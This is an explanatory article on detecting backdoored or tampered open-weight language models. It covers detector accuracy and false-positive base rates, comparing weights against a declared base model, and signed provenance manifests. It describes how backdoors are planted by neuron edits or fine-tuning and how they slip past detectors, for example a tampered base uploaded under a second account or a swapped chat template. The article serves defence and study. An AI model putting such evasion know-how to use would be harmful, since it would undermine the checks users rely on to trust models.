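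The combined detector caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could plausibly range from about 2% to 26%. The edited models in the test also closely resembled those used to fit the detector, because all 114 were made from the same three base models, using two kinds of trigger and a limited range of settings.

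The detector's main limitation is that the researchers tested it only on Lazarus edits. It examines one layer near the end of the model, whereas BadSeek's changes were all in the first layer. There is also little reason to expect it to detect a backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning has spread across the whole model. A clean result is therefore evidence against this method of tampering but little evidence against others.

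In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plant backdoors in five models that read images. The backdoors had success rates of 78% to 100% and cost under $30 per model. An agent that inspected the weights then flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) covers BadEngram, a backdoor that Pillar Security announced in October.

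A broader test gave less encouraging results. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a benchmark with several attack methods and payload types, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some detection techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none could reliably uncover the backdoor itself. Users of a flagged model would know that something might be wrong, but not what to avoid or how to confirm the problem.

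### What a flag means when tampering is rare

Even if a detector catches 91.4% of tampered models, the share of its warnings that are correct depends on how common tampering is, and nobody knows that for public hubs. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has tampered weights and someone scans 100,000 models with the combined detector. Suppose also that every tampered model contains a Lazarus edit, the best case for the detector.

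| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,690 | 90,210 | 99,900 |

The detector flags 9,781 models, of which only 91 are tampered. That is 0.93%, so more than 99 out of every 100 warnings are false. The general formula is:

```
P(tampered | flagged) = p·t / ( p·t + (1 − p)·f )
```

Here p is the share of models that are tampered, t is the detection rate, and f is the false positive rate. When p is very small, almost all flagged models are clean because clean models far outnumber tampered ones. For half the warnings to be correct in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 9.7% to about 0.09%. The Microsoft team tested 31 clean models, which is far too few to measure a rate that low.

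A flag still makes tampering about nine times as likely as it was before the scan. It is more useful if the user already had reason to be suspicious. If 1 in 10 models from a certain kind of uploader were tampered with, about half of the flagged ones would be. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, a clean result would reduce the already small chance of a Lazarus edit to about 1 in 10,000.

A hub could run the fast detector first, then give the flagged models a slower audit. In audits, GPT-6 Astra wrongly identified 1 clean model in 103 as tampered and caught 73% of the edited ones. If its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, auditing the 9,781 flagged models would leave about 67 tampered and 94 clean models, few enough for a team of people to investigate. But the mistakes are probably related, because both methods look for odd neurons and both might wrongly flag a clean model that has them.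 Each of the 9,781 audits could also take up to two hours.

### Comparing a model with its declared base

Detectors that work without a clean copy of the model have to rely on what looks unusual. If the uploader names the base model, an inspector can download it too and subtract its weights from the suspect model's. *Lazare, veni foras* recommends that hubs do this for the models they host.

A Lazarus edit in an otherwise untouched model would be even more obvious than BadSeek's altered first layer, because only a handful of neurons would differ from the original. The edit might stand out even in a fine-tuned model, since fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while Lazarus changes a few sets of weights by a large amount.

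Comparing the weights with the base model's is much less informative when the attacker plants the backdoor by fine-tuning. Almost every weight may differ slightly from the base, and the changes that store the backdoor are mixed in with those that improve the model at its advertised task. An adapter already contains the whole difference from the base, so no subtraction is needed, but the changes are just as hard to interpret.

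Quantization also changes nearly every weight, but an inspector who knows the exact settings can quantize the base model the same way and compare the two copies. Abliterated models are harder to check. Harabor and colleagues note that every one of them differs from its original, so the uploader has a legitimate explanation for the changed weights.

Some researchers are trying to work out how a difference in weights affects a model's behaviour. *Watch the Weights* (2025) presents a method that needs none of the fine-tuning data to find behaviours that fine-tuning has added to an open-weight base model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base. They interpret a neuron by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and at what it adds to the output. This helped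 an auditor find behaviours that had been planted in models, including backdoors. If such methods become reliable, a user could learn both where a backdoor is and what it does. Neither a list of changed weights nor a detector's warning provides both.

All these comparisons assume that the base model is clean. If the publisher, an intruder or poisoned web text introduced a backdoor before release, it is in both copies and doesn't show up in the difference between them. A derivative whose developer made only harmless changes would therefore pass the comparison and still contain the backdoor.

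An attacker could also upload a tampered "base" model under one account and a harmless fine-tune of it under another. To catch this, the inspector has to trace the fine-tune back to the developer's own release rather than trust the parent named on its page. They also need to verify that their copy of the release is genuine.

### Signatures and records of origin

If the developer publishes a file's hash, users can detect some substitutions, such as a file swapped on a mirror site or in a local cache. But an attacker who takes over the developer's hub account can replace the hash along with the file.

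A developer can digitally sign a model's hash with a private key kept somewhere other than the hub, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who controls the developer's hub account can upload a different model, but can't sign it as the developer without the private key.

A signed manifest extends this to a file's history. It can record where a model came from, how it relates to earlier versions, and how it has since been fine-tuned. *Lazare, veni foras* mentions two ways to provide such records. One is an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), an inventory of what went into a model, which the OWASP Foundation, a software-security group, is working on. The other is C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its designers originally meant it for photographs and other media, and have extended it to models and the datasets,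 software and computing environments used to make them.

These records establish who signed a file and whether it has changed since, but not whether the model is safe. Anyone can create a key and use it to put a valid signature on a backdoored model. The makers of PoisonGPT could have signed their upload as "EleuterAI", and a user who didn't notice the missing letter would have seen the check succeed. The user has to know whose key to expect and have a reason to trust its owner.

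Signatures would also have been only a partial defence against Mir2k, who replaced two harmless chat templates with malicious ones four days after uploading the models. If the manifest covered the templates, anyone who had approved the first version would have seen that they had changed. But Mir2k could have signed the new version too, and anyone downloading the model for the first time that day would have had nothing to compare it with.

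An accurate manifest doesn't prevent a backdoor when a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned data. But if someone later discovers that a dataset contains poisoned examples, people could search the manifests to find every model trained on it. At present, they would often have to rely on whatever the uploader chose to write on the model's page.

Provenance is harder to verify for derivatives. Quantizing a model changes the file, so the developer's signature no longer matches, and the volunteer who made the copy has to sign a new manifest that names the original. Each later merge or fine-tune needs another manifest. A user who follows the chain back to the developer learns who claims to have done what at each step. They can repeat some steps, such as quantization with known settings, but not a training run. If one person in the chain kept no record, the user can still identify the final uploader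 but can't trace the model to its source.

A check at download also cannot detect later changes to the file. Someone with access to the computer could change a few neurons in a model that passed every test when it arrived. Its owner would find out only by recalculating the file's hash, for example each time the agent starts.
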